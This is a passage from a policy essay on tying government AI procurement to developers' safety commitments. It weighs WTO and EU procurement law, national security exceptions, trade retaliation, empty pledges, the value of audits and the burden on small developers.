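The biggest obstacle is a rule that members may set only those conditions for bidding that are essential to make sure a supplier can carry out the contract. A safety pledge may not meet that test, because a developer could run an excellent chatbot for a tax office while taking reckless risks with its next model.

The EU and Japan made a similar argument at the WTO against Massachusetts' Burma law, objecting that a company's dealings with Burma had nothing to do with its ability to supply the state. American courts blocked the law before WTO judges could rule, so the point remains open.

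EU law is stricter still. Its 2014 procurement directive requires conditions to relate to the subject of the contract, and its preamble says buyers should not demand a general policy on corporate social responsibility. A French ministry that required a company-wide safety framework would struggle to distinguish that requirement from such a policy. The ministry would have more freedom with a Chinese bidder, because the EU's top court ruled in 2024 that companies from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU cannot insist on equal treatment.

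Governments could reduce the problem by attaching the requirement to the product. The contract would require outside tests of the model being sold and of any later version supplied under it. Since developers usually sell much the same models to governments and the public, this would cover much of their work. It would miss models used only internally, and a developer could prepare a carefully tested version just for officials. Nordhaus found the same weakness in carbon charges on traded products.

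The procurement agreement also has a security exception for purchases that are "indispensable for national security or for national defence purposes". A defence ministry could rely on it when choosing a model for military planning, but it would be hard to justify using it for a labour department's chatbot. A separate exception for public safety fits a safety pledge better, but the government would have to show that the rule was necessary and treated countries alike.

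A government that loses a WTO case might face few consequences. The WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so the government can often stall by appealing. Its trading partners could still respond in other ways.

### Objections

A country with leading AI companies might write the rule to suit them. There is some reason to suspect this of the United States, whose purchasing policies that address a model's reliability also favour American AI. Publishing the conditions and accepting foreign evaluators would help show good faith, but the best evidence would be the results. If no foreign developer ever qualified and no domestic one ever failed, other countries would be right to call the rule protectionist.

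Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments. If it published a safety framework and passed every check, a rule based only on safety would have to allow purchases from it. American agencies would probably still refuse to buy from it on security grounds. In that case, American sales would give a Chinese developer no reason to comply with the safety rule.

**Retaliation.** China has used purchasing exclusions too. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American chipmaker Micron, which warned that it could lose more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on rare earth exports, then suspended many of them the next month after talks with Washington. Its draft export controls on AI, from October 2026, could give it another way to retaliate. If the final version restricted the release of new models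 abroad, companies that rely on Chinese open weights would keep their existing copies but could lose access to later models.

American developers would lose little if China excluded them in return, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. Other industries would be more exposed and would lobby against the rule. China would have less reason to object to a general rule than to a ban on a named company, especially since it makes developers of public chatbots pass a security assessment. But it could retaliate even without a good legal argument. The Trump administration's reported hesitation over adding DeepSeek to the Entity List suggests that fear of a reaction can keep a government from imposing a penalty at all.

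American retaliation may be the greater worry for Europe and most other places. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December the US trade representative's office named Mistral among European firms that could face restrictions over the EU's treatment of American technology companies. A European rule that excluded an American developer would be an obvious target, even if the developer had ignored conditions that Mistral met.

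**Empty pledges.** Developers might sign whatever gives them access and carry on as before. Countries can do something similar. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. The task force now assesses whether a country's rules achieve results, as well as whether they exist.

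Auditors of AI developers could do the same by looking for decisions that went against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying a release or restricting a feature. If a framework has never changed a decision, it may be because every model was safe or because nobody took the framework seriously. Auditors would need access to internal records to tell which, and some developers would resist giving that access more strongly than they would resist the pledge.

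**Small developers.** Audits have fixed costs that a start-up might not be able to pay, though a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue would hardly notice them. A badly designed rule could therefore leave government contracts to the few largest developers. The government can avoid much of this by exempting less capable models and paying for the tests. Most small firms also build on another developer's model, and they could rely on that developer's certificate if they had not retrained the model in ways that weakened its safeguards.

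The exemption could not extend to every small company, because a small team with a very capable model can cause as much harm as a large team. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That revenue threshold is reasonable for a law that imposes paperwork on a whole industry, but a purchasing rule should depend on what the model can do.
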